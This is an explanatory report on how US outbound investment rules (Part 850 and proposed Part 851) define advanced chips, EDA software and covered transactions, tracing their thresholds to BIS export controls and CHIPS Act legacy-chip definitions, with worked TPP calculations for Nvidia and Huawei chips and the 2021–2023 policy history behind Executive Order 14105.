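# How outbound investment rules define advanced semiconductors and chip design software

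## What an outbound investment rule is and which parts of the chip industry it covers

Under an outbound investment rule, a government bans its own people and companies from making certain investments in foreign companies, or requires them to report those investments. The United States has the most detailed one. President Biden ordered it in August 2023, and the regulations that carry it out, known as Part 850 after their place in the federal code, took effect on 2 January 2025. They cover investment in companies tied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence. Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposal of 22 October 2026, would replace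 Part 850 with a new Part 851. Part 850 remains the law until a final version takes effect.

### Export controls, inbound screening and outbound rules

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave a country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them, mostly by requiring licences. A recent BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), requires, among other things, a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are going to a company headquartered in the United States.

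Inbound screening applies to foreign money entering a country. In the United States, a group of government agencies called the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does this screening. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), CFIUS reviews a small subset of inbound deals, mainly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of a US business.

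An outbound investment rule applies to domestic money invested abroad. Suppose a venture capital firm in California buys a tenth of a chip design company in Shanghai. The firm ships no chips and hands over no blueprints, so BIS may have nothing to license, and CFIUS has no role because no foreigner is buying an American business. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which introduced the final text of Part 850, lists what tends to come with American money besides cash: prestige, help with management, introductions to investors and talent, access to markets, and easier fundraising later. The Treasury calls these "intangible benefits", and much of the rule is designed to keep them from sensitive companies.

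CFIUS reviews deals one at a time, but the outbound programme has no such review, so investors must classify their own deals. The law firm Davis Polk's guide *Final outbound investment rule released* (2024) stresses the burden this places on investors, who face civil penalties for misclassifying a deal and criminal penalties for doing so wilfully.

### The test in the US rule

An investor working through Part 850 has four things to establish.

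The rule applies to US persons, a term that covers US citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under US law (with their foreign branches), and anyone who is in the United States. A US person who holds more than half the votes in a foreign company, or manages a foreign fund as its general partner or investment adviser, must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent the company or fund from making a banned investment, and must report any reportable one. A US person who is an executive at a foreign firm that no US person controls need only stay out of the decision when the firm considers a deal that the rule would forbid to a US person.

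The standard covered transaction is a purchase of shares in a private company. The Treasury Department's definition also includes options and convertible loans, their later conversion into shares, loans that carry a share of profits or a right to appoint directors, joint ventures, and purchases of land or plant in China to start a listed activity there. A stake in a foreign investment fund is covered if the investor knows that the fund will probably invest in Chinese companies in the three sectors and the fund then makes a covered investment. The definition excludes ordinary bank loans and most purchases of publicly traded shares, provided that the buyer of the shares gets no more than the usual protections of a minority shareholder.

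A company counts as tied to a country of concern if it has its headquarters or principal place of business in China, if it is organised under Chinese law, or if Chinese persons or the Chinese state hold at least half of it. A company from elsewhere can also qualify if it holds an interest or a board seat in a Chinese company engaged in a listed activity, and more than 50 per cent of its own revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses is attributable to such Chinese companies. Davis Polk gives the example of a non-Chinese company that spent most of last year's capital budget on a factory for its Chinese subsidiary.

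Below 50 per cent the position is less clear. Commenters asked the Treasury to confirm that investing in such a parent company would not count as an indirect investment in its Chinese subsidiary, and the Treasury declined. Davis Polk object, with some justice, that the 50 per cent test would serve little purpose if a small subsidiary could bring the whole group under the rule. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the proposed Part 851 would widen the definition of Chinese ties further, to include any company whose management a Chinese person can direct, by contract or otherwise.

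Part 850 contains two lists of activities, and a company with the required tie to China that engages in any of them is a "covered foreign person". The company must be doing the work itself at the time of the deal, but pausing the work while it raises money does not exempt it. A company that raises money specifically to start a listed activity is also covered. Davis Polk finds no clear answer in the Treasury's guidance on whether the rule covers a company with a vague plan to move into chips in a few years.

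The rule generally applies only if the investor knew the relevant facts or had reason to know them. An investor who did not make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" may count as having had reason to know. Commenters pointed out that such inquiries are hard to make in China, and several asked for a safe harbour for investors who complete specified steps. The Treasury refused and said it would instead consider all the circumstances of each inquiry.

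If every answer is yes, the transaction is either prohibited or notifiable. The US person may not make a prohibited transaction, and the Treasury can order an investor who has made one to sell. A notifiable transaction may go ahead, but the investor must report it to the Treasury, normally within 30 days of completion. The Treasury reserves the ban for technologies that it thinks pose a "particularly acute" threat, and uses the reports to learn how much American money is going into the other covered technologies, and where.

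If a Chinese company designs, fabricates or packages a chip that the prohibited list does not describe, the investment is notifiable, even if the chip is for a washing machine. The technical thresholds therefore determine whether an investment in a chip company is banned or only has to be reported. The exception is a company on certain US government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List. Investing in such a company is prohibited if it carries on any listed activity, including one that would otherwise only be notifiable.

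### How an AI chip is made

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that carries many connected electronic devices. Most of these are transistors, tiny switches that turn current on and off. A large AI chip has tens of billions of them. Several companies usually share the work of making such a chip.

A chip begins with a design company, of which Nvidia is the best known and Beijing's Cambricon is a Chinese example. Such companies are often called "fabless" because they own no factory. Their engineers describe what the chip should do in a specialised programming language, then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to simulate the description, translate it into a network of logic gates, position the gates and route the wires between them. Other EDA programs check that the layout obeys the factory's rules and that signals will arrive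 on time. Nobody could place billions of transistors by hand, so a designer without EDA software cannot produce a modern chip. Separate companies make this software, including Synopsys and Cadence, two of the largest, in the United States and Empyrean in China.

The finished layout goes to a fabricator, called a foundry if it makes chips to other companies' designs, as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in Shanghai do. The fabricator starts with a wafer, a blank disc of silicon. It lays down thin films, projects the circuit pattern onto them with light (lithography), etches away unwanted material and implants other elements to change how the silicon conducts. Hundreds of such steps build up the transistors and then the layers of metal wiring above them. One wafer holds many copies of the chip, each called a die. Other companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Naura in China, make the machines used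 in these steps.

The next step is packaging. In its simplest form, a packaging company cuts the wafer into dies, mounts each on a base, connects it to the outside and seals it. AI chips need more complex packaging because they depend on very fast memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies and connecting them with vertical wires called through-silicon vias. The packager then places the stacks beside the processor on a shared base with dense wiring. Stacking is called 3D assembly, the side-by-side arrangement is called 2.5D, and both are forms of advanced packaging. The packaged chip must then be tested, often by the same contractor that packaged it. A firm that does both is called an outsourced assembly and test company, or OSAT, a term that also appears in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Examples include ASE in Taiwan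 and JCET in China.

When different companies design and fabricate a chip, the test above applies to each separately. If a designer in Beijing sends its layouts to a foundry in Taiwan, the designer is a covered foreign person because it designs chips. Having a Chinese customer does not make the foundry a covered foreign person, so an American may invest in it unless it meets the test in some other way.

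### Nodes, transistors and kinds of memory

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, called a technology node, after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The industry moved from 28 to 16 or 14, then to 7, 5 and 3. Newer nodes have smaller numbers, fit more transistors into the same area and generally make them use less power. The number once corresponded roughly to a real dimension, such as the length of a transistor's gate (the part that switches the current), but it no longer does. Neighbouring gates on a "7-nanometre" chip are more than 50 nanometres apart. The names also don't match between companies. In 2021 Intel gave the name "Intel 7" to a version of its 10-nanometre process, which it considered comparable to what competitors sold under that number. A regulator who writes a node into law is therefore using a marketing label, though people in the industry understand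 it well enough.

The shape of the transistor is a firmer criterion than the name of the process, because an electron microscope can show it whatever the manufacturer calls the process. In a planar transistor, the channel that carries the current lies flat in the surface of the silicon, with the gate on top. As engineers shrank this design, the gate controlled the channel less well, and current leaked through transistors that were switched off. Engineers therefore raised the channel into a thin fin and wrapped the gate around three sides of it, a design called the FinFET. In the newest chips, the gate surrounds the channel completely. Both designs are non-planar. Part 850 uses both shape and node as criteria for logic chips, and either a non-planar transistor or a node of 16/14 nanometres or less is enough for a ban.

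Logic chips perform computations, while memory chips store data. The two kinds of memory that matter here are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) and NAND flash. DRAM holds each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the data are lost when the power goes off. DRAM serves as a computer's working memory, and the memory stacks beside an AI processor are also made of it. NAND flash traps charge in an insulated cell and keeps it without power, which makes it suitable for long-term storage. Manufacturers improve NAND mainly by adding layers of cells, so the number of layers is a better measure of progress than the node. China's leading memory makers are CXMT for DRAM and YMTC for NAND.

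### What the activity verbs mean

Export controls apply to items, so BIS can describe a chip by its computing power, using measures such as total processing performance and performance density, and then restrict where that chip may go. An investor, however, buys part of a company, which may have many different activities. Part 850 therefore uses technical descriptions of products and adds a verb for what the target company does with them, such as "designs" or "fabricates". The semiconductor lists rely mostly on five verbs.

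| Verb | Meaning in Part 850 | Where the semiconductor lists use it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | No definition | Chips |
| Fabricate | To form devices, such as transistors and diodes, on a wafer of semiconductor material | Chips |
| Package | To assemble the die with parts such as lead frames and substrates, so as to protect it and connect it electrically | Chips |
| Develop | To engage in "any stages prior to serial production", from design research to prototypes and pilot production | EDA software, manufacturing equipment, supercomputers |
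| Produce | To engage in any stage after development, including manufacture, assembly, inspection and testing | EDA software, manufacturing equipment, supercomputers |

"Develop" is very wide. A start-up with an unfinished EDA program and no customers already develops it. "Fabricate" is narrower than everyday usage, since a supplier of blank wafers or chemicals forms no transistors and so fabricates nothing. Companies that merely buy chips, or that use EDA software to do their own design work, do not develop or produce those products either. (The design work may of course be a listed activity in its own right.)

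As worded, Part 850 does not appear to cover a Chinese company that only tests other firms' finished chips. Testing is part of the definition of "produce", but the entries for chips do not use that verb, and the definition of "package" does not mention testing. The proposed Part 851 would cover such a company, since it would make the development or production of any other chip notifiable, including testing and assembly, according to Rhodium Group.

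The missing definition of "design" probably causes little trouble in ordinary cases. When commenters asked for a definition of "joint venture", the Treasury relied on the term's ordinary meaning, and the same approach would easily cover Cambricon or Nvidia. It is less helpful for a firm that licenses a block of circuitry for other companies to build into their chips, because it is unclear whether that firm has designed an integrated circuit or only part of one.

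Any amount of a listed activity is enough for a company to fall under the Treasury's rule. Several commenters had asked for a minimum, and one warned that without it the rule would catch deals with no bearing on national security, because a target might do a small amount of listed work unrelated to the investment. The Treasury answered that a threshold would be hard to administer, that a small activity in a young company can grow quickly with American help, and that nobody had shown how to confine the benefits of an investment to the harmless parts of a business. This reasoning is persuasive for a start-up with forty employees, but less so for a large manufacturer with a small chip design team, where an investor's contacts and advice may never reach that team. The Treasury partly addresses this by counting the listed activities of the company receiving the money, and not those of its parent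 or sister companies. A group that keeps its chip work in a separate company may therefore find it easier to raise American capital for its other businesses, although Davis Polk considers it unclear how the rule treats work done by the target's own subsidiaries.

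## How the first thresholds for advanced chips were set, 2022 to 2023

Most of the numerical limits for chips in Part 850 come from export controls. The Treasury took the performance limits for AI chips from an entry that BIS created in an October 2022 rule and rewrote a year later. It took the limits for logic and memory factories from another part of the 2022 rule. BIS designed both sets to restrict what China could buy or build with American help, and the Treasury later applied them to companies seeking American investment.

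### The October 2022 test for AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, introduced a licence requirement for sending the most powerful AI chips to China. BIS announced that it would refuse most applications. It argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and track its own citizens.

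BIS defined the chips in a new entry on the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of items subject to specific export controls, under export control classification number (ECCN) 3A090. A chip had to meet two conditions to be covered. Its connections to other chips, excluding ordinary working memory, had to carry a total of at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions. Its calculating speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800.

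Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A circuit for 8-bit numbers is smaller than one for 16-bit numbers, so an AI chip can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800.

The bandwidth condition reflects how companies train large AI models. They split the work across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, so a fast chip with slow connections is idle much of the time. The condition also kept the control from covering powerful chips that are mostly used on their own. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale the same month, was well above 4,800 but had no fast link to other chips, so 3A090 did not cover it.

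The two numbers closely match those of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. Its link to other chips, called NVLink, carries 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had already told shareholders in August 2022 that the government was demanding licences for the A100, its successor the H100, and any later chip with speed and bandwidth roughly equal to the A100's.

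Since the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by making chips that failed one. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same calculating speed for AI but with the link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same with the H100, whose link carries 900 gigabytes a second, and called the result the H800. The H800's calculating speed was more than three times the limit of 4,800, but Nvidia could still sell it in China without a licence. The slower link was inconvenient, but good engineers could work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention in the winter of 2024 to 2025.

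Exporters also complained that they could not calculate a chip's score under the 2022 rule. The rule counted "operations" without defining them, and its notes included bit manipulation, which one commenter thought might cover almost any data processing, even in a network router. The rule also set an operation's bit length by its longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so a literal reading doubled the A100's score from 4,992 to 9,984, although BIS's own example supported the lower figure. Another commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

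### The 2023 formulas

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote 3A090 in October 2023, after learning that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips inside them. It dropped the bandwidth condition. (In reply to one commenter BIS wrote that it was keeping the condition, but the new text of 3A090 has none. A limit of 150 gigabytes a second survives in a separate entry with much lighter controls.) In its place BIS introduced two measures with formulas:

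TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Running an AI model consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices, and each matrix multiplication breaks down into many multiply-accumulates, so AI chips have special circuits for them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of Nvidia's circuits, from 2017, which performed 64 multiply-accumulates in each tick of the chip's clock.

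The 2 in the formula is there because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Anyone with a data sheet can therefore take the advertised figure and multiply it by the bit length. Several rules settle which figure to use:

- The speed is the theoretical maximum, which BIS takes to be the highest value that the manufacturer advertises.
- If the chip handles several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest TPP counts.
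- The bit length is that of the longer number going into the multiplication, so the length of the running total no longer matters.
- The scores of all the processing units on the chip are added together.
- Only "dense" performance counts. Many recent chips can skip zeros in matrices that contain a lot of them, and manufacturers like to advertise the resulting figure, which is twice as high.

The applicable die area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors. It excludes the memory stacks beside an AI processor and any silicon made with older, planar transistors. If planar silicon counted, a designer could lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap, older dies to the same package. A chip made entirely with planar transistors has an applicable die area of zero, so its performance density is undefined and presumably only the TPP limit can apply to it.

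BIS then divided the chips into two tiers. The upper tier, 3A090.a, is the one that Part 850 uses. A chip belongs to it if it has either

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92. Exporters could send these chips to China after giving BIS 25 days' notice, if BIS did not object and the chips were not for military use. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both tiers if their TPP is under 4,800. The RTX 4090's TPP, about 5,285, was too high for this exemption, and Nvidia soon released a slower version for China.

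### The sums for real chips

The table applies the formulas to nine chips. The figures for the A100, H100 and L4 come from Nvidia's data sheets and technical papers. Those for the H20, L20 and L2 come from specifications that appeared in the trade press in late 2023. Those for the Ascend 910 come from Huawei's launch of the chip in 2019 and a conference talk that year. The A800 and H800 have the same speed and die as the A100 and H100, from which they derive.

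| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, dense (trillions) | TPP | Applicable area (mm²) | Performance density | In 3A090.a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Yes, on TPP and on density |
| Nvidia H100, H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes, on TPP and on density |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 256 | 4,096 | 456 | 8.98 | Yes, on density alone |
| Nvidia L4 | 121 | 1,936 | 294.5 | 6.57 | Yes, on density alone |
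| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | No |
| Nvidia L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 608.5 | 3.14 | No |
| Nvidia L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 294.5 | 5.24 | No |

The rule on dense performance halves the figure used for the H100. The chip's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that assumes the chip can skip zeros, so the formula uses 989.5 trillion. The Ascend 910 has a second logic die of 168 square millimetres for input and output. If that die counts, the chip's performance density falls to 6.56, which is still above the limit.

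Both limits in 3A090.a are just below the A100's scores, at 96 per cent for TPP and 98 per cent for density. BIS had therefore kept its 2022 benchmark, a chip then three years old, and added density as a second way to compare other chips with it.

BIS explained that it also wanted a density limit because, with a limit on TPP alone, a Chinese buyer could get round the rule by purchasing more, smaller chips that together matched the restricted ones. If a designer cut the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the density would still be 6.04, because computing power and area shrink together. All three would therefore fall under 3A090.a. The L4, a small data-centre chip, is a real example.

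The rule does not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600. If an A100 were split into four chips, each would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the rule, whatever its performance density. A cluster of these chips would need more connections, space and power to do the same work, so splitting chips is a poor but possible way around the rule.

To stay outside 3A090.a, a chip with a TPP just below 4,800 must also have a density under 5.92, which requires about 811 square millimetres of non-planar silicon. The largest die that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure is about 858 square millimetres, so the chip must either be nearly as big as a single die can be, and correspondingly expensive, or be spread over several dies.

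Like the A800 under the old limits, Nvidia's next products for China fell just below the new ones. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just short of the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins for a chip of its density. The L20 has a density of 3.14, and 3.2 would have put it in that tier. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the tier's minimum of 1,600. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100, with much of its computing power disabled. Since the whole die counts as applicable area, disabling circuits lowers the density as well as the TPP.

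With the bandwidth condition gone, Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900-gigabyte-a-second link as the H100. It also used faster memory, which delivers about 4 terabytes a second against 3.35 for the H100. Neither formula takes memory into account, which is a weakness because some AI work depends more on memory than on arithmetic. When a trained language model writes an answer, the chip must fetch a large part of the model from memory for each new word, and the processors often wait for the data. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but it can run such a model much better than that figure suggests.

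TPP also counts ten operations on 8-bit numbers the same as five on 16-bit numbers. This weighting was fair while developers needed the longer numbers. As they have learned to train and run models with shorter numbers, they have got more useful work out of the same TPP. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, nearly as many as the A100 performs at 16 bits.

### Fixed limits and moving chips

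Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, performance grows about elevenfold in five years, while the threshold of 4,800 stays fixed. They estimate the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times before a loosening of US licensing policy for China, which could reduce it to 3.54 times.

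A fixed limit was consistent with American policy at the time. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, replaced the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals with that of keeping "as large a lead as possible". A fixed limit lets the lead grow as long as China depends on imported chips, whereas one that rose with technology would have kept the lead constant. BIS did, however, promise to review its numbers regularly and said that some might need to change.

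A fixed performance threshold in an export rule covers more American products each year. In an investment rule, the same threshold covers more Chinese companies each year, as their engineers reach a level that was exceptional in 2020. By Huawei's figures, its Ascend 910C performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 12,800. A start-up with far more modest ambitions than Huawei's may now design a chip with a TPP above 4,800, which would bar American investors from funding it.

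Someone also has to check whether a chip meets the thresholds. Under the 2023 rule, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that AI processors use). In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that this test did not work well enough, because chips with fewer transistors could also meet the limits of 3A090. The L4, with about 36 billion transistors, is one example. A customer could lie about a chip's performance, and the foundry's contract might forbid it to study the design. Even if the foundry did study the design, it might not be able to tell how fast the finished chip would be. A customer could also order dies that raised no suspicion and have another company package them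 into something more powerful.

BIS concluded that controls should rest more on facts that a manufacturer can verify, such as the technology node, which the foundry always knows, and the number of transistors. Investors have one advantage over foundries, because a company that wants money will usually answer questions about its products. But a young company may have no finished chip or data sheet, in which case the investor must rely on the performance its engineers hope to achieve.

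### Limits for logic and memory factories

The 2022 rule had already used the technology node, in a part that dealt with factories. BIS could require licences for American machines, but American citizens could also help a Chinese factory with equipment from elsewhere, for instance by servicing a Japanese tool. BIS therefore required US persons to obtain a licence before shipping, or helping to ship, or servicing anything that they knew a Chinese factory would use to develop or produce chips, if the factory made any of the following:

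- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or at a node of 16/14 nanometres or less
- DRAM at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash with 128 layers or more

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a memory chip's repeating pattern, so a smaller half-pitch means more memory in the same area. "16/14" refers to one generation, which TSMC sold as 16 nanometres and Samsung and Intel sold as 14.

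This part of the rule resembles an investment rule more than the AI chip test does. BIS regulated what Americans did and identified Chinese factories by what they made, without measuring any particular chip. The Treasury could carry the three limits into Part 850 almost unchanged.

For logic chips, the transistor-shape and node criteria each cover some chips that the other would miss. Intel introduced non-planar transistors in 2012 at 22 nanometres, a process that the shape criterion covers even though it is well above the node limit. The node limit covers the 12-nanometre process that GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, announced in 2016, even though that process is planar.

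BIS argued that chips with smaller dimensions run faster, use less power and hold more data, and that these qualities matter for the heavy computing needed to simulate missiles and nuclear explosions. It also said that the newest transistor design, gate-all-around, could make chips 50 per cent faster than older designs and resists radiation, which makes it attractive for military satellites. These arguments do not explain why the limit should be 16/14 nanometres rather than 22 or 10.

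The limits were probably chosen to match the state of Chinese industry. SMIC had made 14-nanometre chips with non-planar transistors since 2019. YMTC had announced a 128-layer NAND chip in 2020, and CXMT was selling DRAM of the 19-nanometre class and working on the next generation. Each limit was at or very near the most advanced level that a Chinese manufacturer had then reached in volume production, so it would deny American help to the newest production lines but not to older ones.

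One commenter objected that the controls would have little effect on China's military because it relies mostly on older chips, which China can make itself. BIS accepted that some Chinese weapons don't need the newest chips but maintained that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. If both points are true, the limits make more sense as a way to hold back future weapons and AI than as a way to weaken China's existing forces.

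### Older chips in the CHIPS Act

Another American law from 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act, required a definition of older chips rather than advanced ones. The act set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories in the United States. A company that accepts the money must promise not to materially expand its chipmaking capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. Congress made an exception for older technology, which it called legacy semiconductors.

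The task of defining legacy chips fell to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that runs the CHIPS Act subsidy programme. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) allows a company that has taken subsidies to expand an existing factory for legacy chips, or to build a new one if customers in the host country will use at least 85 per cent of the output by value. NIST wanted to keep subsidised companies from helping China to flood the world market with cheap chips, on which American industry and the armed forces might come to depend, so it had reason to define legacy chips narrowly.

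In the Act, Congress defined a legacy logic chip as one of the 28-nanometre generation or older. NIST specified that this means a chip with planar transistors whose gates are at least 28 nanometres long. DRAM counts as legacy if its half-pitch is greater than 18 nanometres, and NAND if it has fewer than 128 layers, provided that neither uses certain experimental memory technologies. NIST also excluded from the legacy category chips that it considers critical to national security, whatever their age.

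NIST first proposed to exclude every chip with 3D packaging from the legacy category. Several companies pointed out that manufacturers had for decades stacked old dies and joined them with simple wires, and that such stacks are far too slow for AI. NIST agreed, and the final rule excludes 3D-packaged chips only if they use advanced methods, such as through-silicon vias or the direct attachment of one die to another.

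For memory, the two rules meet exactly. A DRAM chip at 18 nanometres is advanced under the export rule, and one just above that is legacy. NIST chose its numbers to be consistent with the export controls, and it turned down commenters who wanted more advanced memory to count as legacy. For logic, the rules leave a gap:

| Logic chip | CHIPS Act rule | 2022 export rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planar, 28 nm or older | Legacy | Below the limit |
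| Planar, between 28 and 16 nm (for example 22 or 20 nm) | Not legacy | Below the limit |
| Non-planar, any node | Not legacy | Advanced |
| Any shape, 16/14 nm or less | Not legacy | Advanced |

The chips in the second row are neither legacy nor advanced. They include chips made on TSMC's 20-nanometre process, which produced the processor for Apple's iPhone 6 in 2014, and on the 22-nanometre processes that several foundries derived from their 28-nanometre ones and still run. These are ordinary commercial products, such as display drivers and wireless chips.

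Two commenters asked NIST to close the gap by counting every planar technology derived from the 28-nanometre generation as legacy, which they considered more consistent with the export rule. NIST refused because it feared that a subsidised company would slightly improve its 28-nanometre process and build a large new factory for it in China, the kind of expansion Congress had meant to stop.

This reasoning fits the purpose of the subsidy rule, but NIST's wording does not quite achieve that purpose. NIST acknowledged that in some very advanced processes the gate is longer than the node name suggests. If that is also true of a planar process sold as 22 nanometres, its gates might measure 28 nanometres, and the chip would be legacy by gate length but not by node name.

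Part 850 has no such gap, since every logic chip below the limits for a ban is notifiable.

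## Why the United States moved from controlling chip exports to controlling investment, 2021 to 2023

The export controls of October 2022 restricted what Americans could sell to advanced Chinese chip factories and what other help they could provide. With few exceptions, Americans could still buy stakes in the companies that owned the factories. Some members of Congress had wanted to regulate such investments since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service. They tried in 2018, when Congress gave CFIUS wider powers over inbound deals. After businesses objected, Congress weakened or dropped the outbound provisions and reformed export controls instead.

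### From bills in Congress to Executive Order 14105

The idea returned in 2021, when Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn circulated a draft of the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act. In *Statement for the Record* (2024), her testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Sarah Bauerle Danzman recalls that the draft aimed both to protect national security and to make American supply chains more resilient. She and Emily Kilcrease had criticised the second aim in the Atlantic Council's *Sand in the Silicon* (2022). They argued that supply chains were fragile mainly because it did not pay to produce at home or to use several suppliers, and that subsidies would solve this problem better. Later drafts of the bill left supply chains out.

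The White House was also interested. In 2021 Jake Sullivan told an AI conference that the administration was studying investments that "could circumvent the spirit of export controls", according to Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* (August 2023). Members of Congress disagreed about how to control investment. The Congressional Research Service lists bills that would have required investors to report deals, banned investment in certain sectors, set up a government review of each deal (a "reverse CFIUS") or imposed sanctions on named Chinese companies.

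In July 2023 the Senate attached the Outbound Investment Transparency Act to the annual defence bill. The act, described in Kirkland & Ellis' *US Department of the Treasury Releases Final Rule Implementing Executive Order* (2025), would have required investments to be reported but would not have banned any. It covered more technologies than the later Treasury rule, including hypersonics and satellite communications, and applied to Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. Congress left it out of the final defence act.

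By then the president had acted on his own. On 9 August 2023 Biden (2023) issued *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, better known as Executive Order 14105, which declared a national emergency and told the Treasury to write regulations on investment in three sectors in China. His authority came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during such an emergency. The Treasury published an outline of the regulations the same day, called an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. The notice had no legal force, but in it the Treasury described what it was considering and asked more than eighty questions. It received 60 letters in reply.

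### The official argument

The order and the outline justify the controls in five steps:

1. The Chinese government removes barriers between civilian and military industry, so a commercial company's advances can reach the armed forces.
2. Advanced chips, AI and quantum technology will improve weapons, military planning, surveillance and codebreaking.
3. Existing controls leave a gap. An American who may not sell a technology to a Chinese company may still fund that company's attempt to develop it.
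4. American investors bring intangible benefits, such as management help, introductions, talent and standing, as well as money.
5. The money and the help can speed up Chinese work on these technologies enough to endanger the United States.

The United States had already used the claims about China's military and the uses of chips to justify its export controls. The other three claims apply only to investment, and the evidence for them is uneven.

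There is good evidence that export controls left a gap for investment, which US officials saw as a loophole, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Anatomy of a Technology Blockade*. The clearest case is SJSemi, a Chinese company that began as a joint venture between SMIC and the packaging company JCET. The Commerce Department restricted exports to SJSemi in 2020 by putting it on the Entity List. About a year later, the California venture capital firm Walden International invested $35 million in it. *The CCP's Investors* (2024), an investigative report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, documents the deal. Qualcomm, the US chip company, told the committee that it had stopped exporting to SJSemi after the listing.

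Rhodium Group identifies another gap in export controls for very new technologies, because BIS needs precise technical standards before it can control an item and those standards do not yet exist. An investment control can apply earlier, while a start-up is still developing its product.

The committee also shows that American investors gave companies advice, contacts and training as well as money. Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, sat on SMIC's board from 2001 to 2018, and for part of that time he also ran Cadence, the EDA software company. By his own account, he advised AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines, on strategy and building its team, brought in new shareholders and helped it find customers. Another venture firm, GGV, worked with Tsinghua University in Beijing to run a financial management course for the companies it supported.

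Much of this evidence comes from investors' own claims about how useful they are, which they make to win deals. But Walden also told the committee that it often helps the companies it invests in find staff and other investors. Walden was under investigation for helping Chinese chip companies and had reason to play down such help, so this statement deserves more weight than its marketing.

It is much harder to establish whether the help made Chinese companies succeed sooner. The committee calls American money "critical" to SMIC's early growth, but Walden invested about $52 million there, while the Chinese state has given SMIC billions. AMEC's founder brought valuable knowledge to the company before any American fund invested, having spent much of his career at Applied Materials and Lam Research, two American makers of chip machinery. The committee also cites research showing that companies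 with foreign venture capital are more likely to list their shares abroad and to work with prestigious banks and law firms, but foreign investors may have picked the more promising companies. Separating the two explanations would require comparing similar companies with and without American backers, which the committee did not do.

### How much American money went into Chinese chips

American officials did not know how much American money was going into Chinese chip companies, because investors did not have to report it. The Treasury asked the public for data in the first question of the chip section of its outline. Researchers had to rely on commercial databases, which record only disclosed deals.

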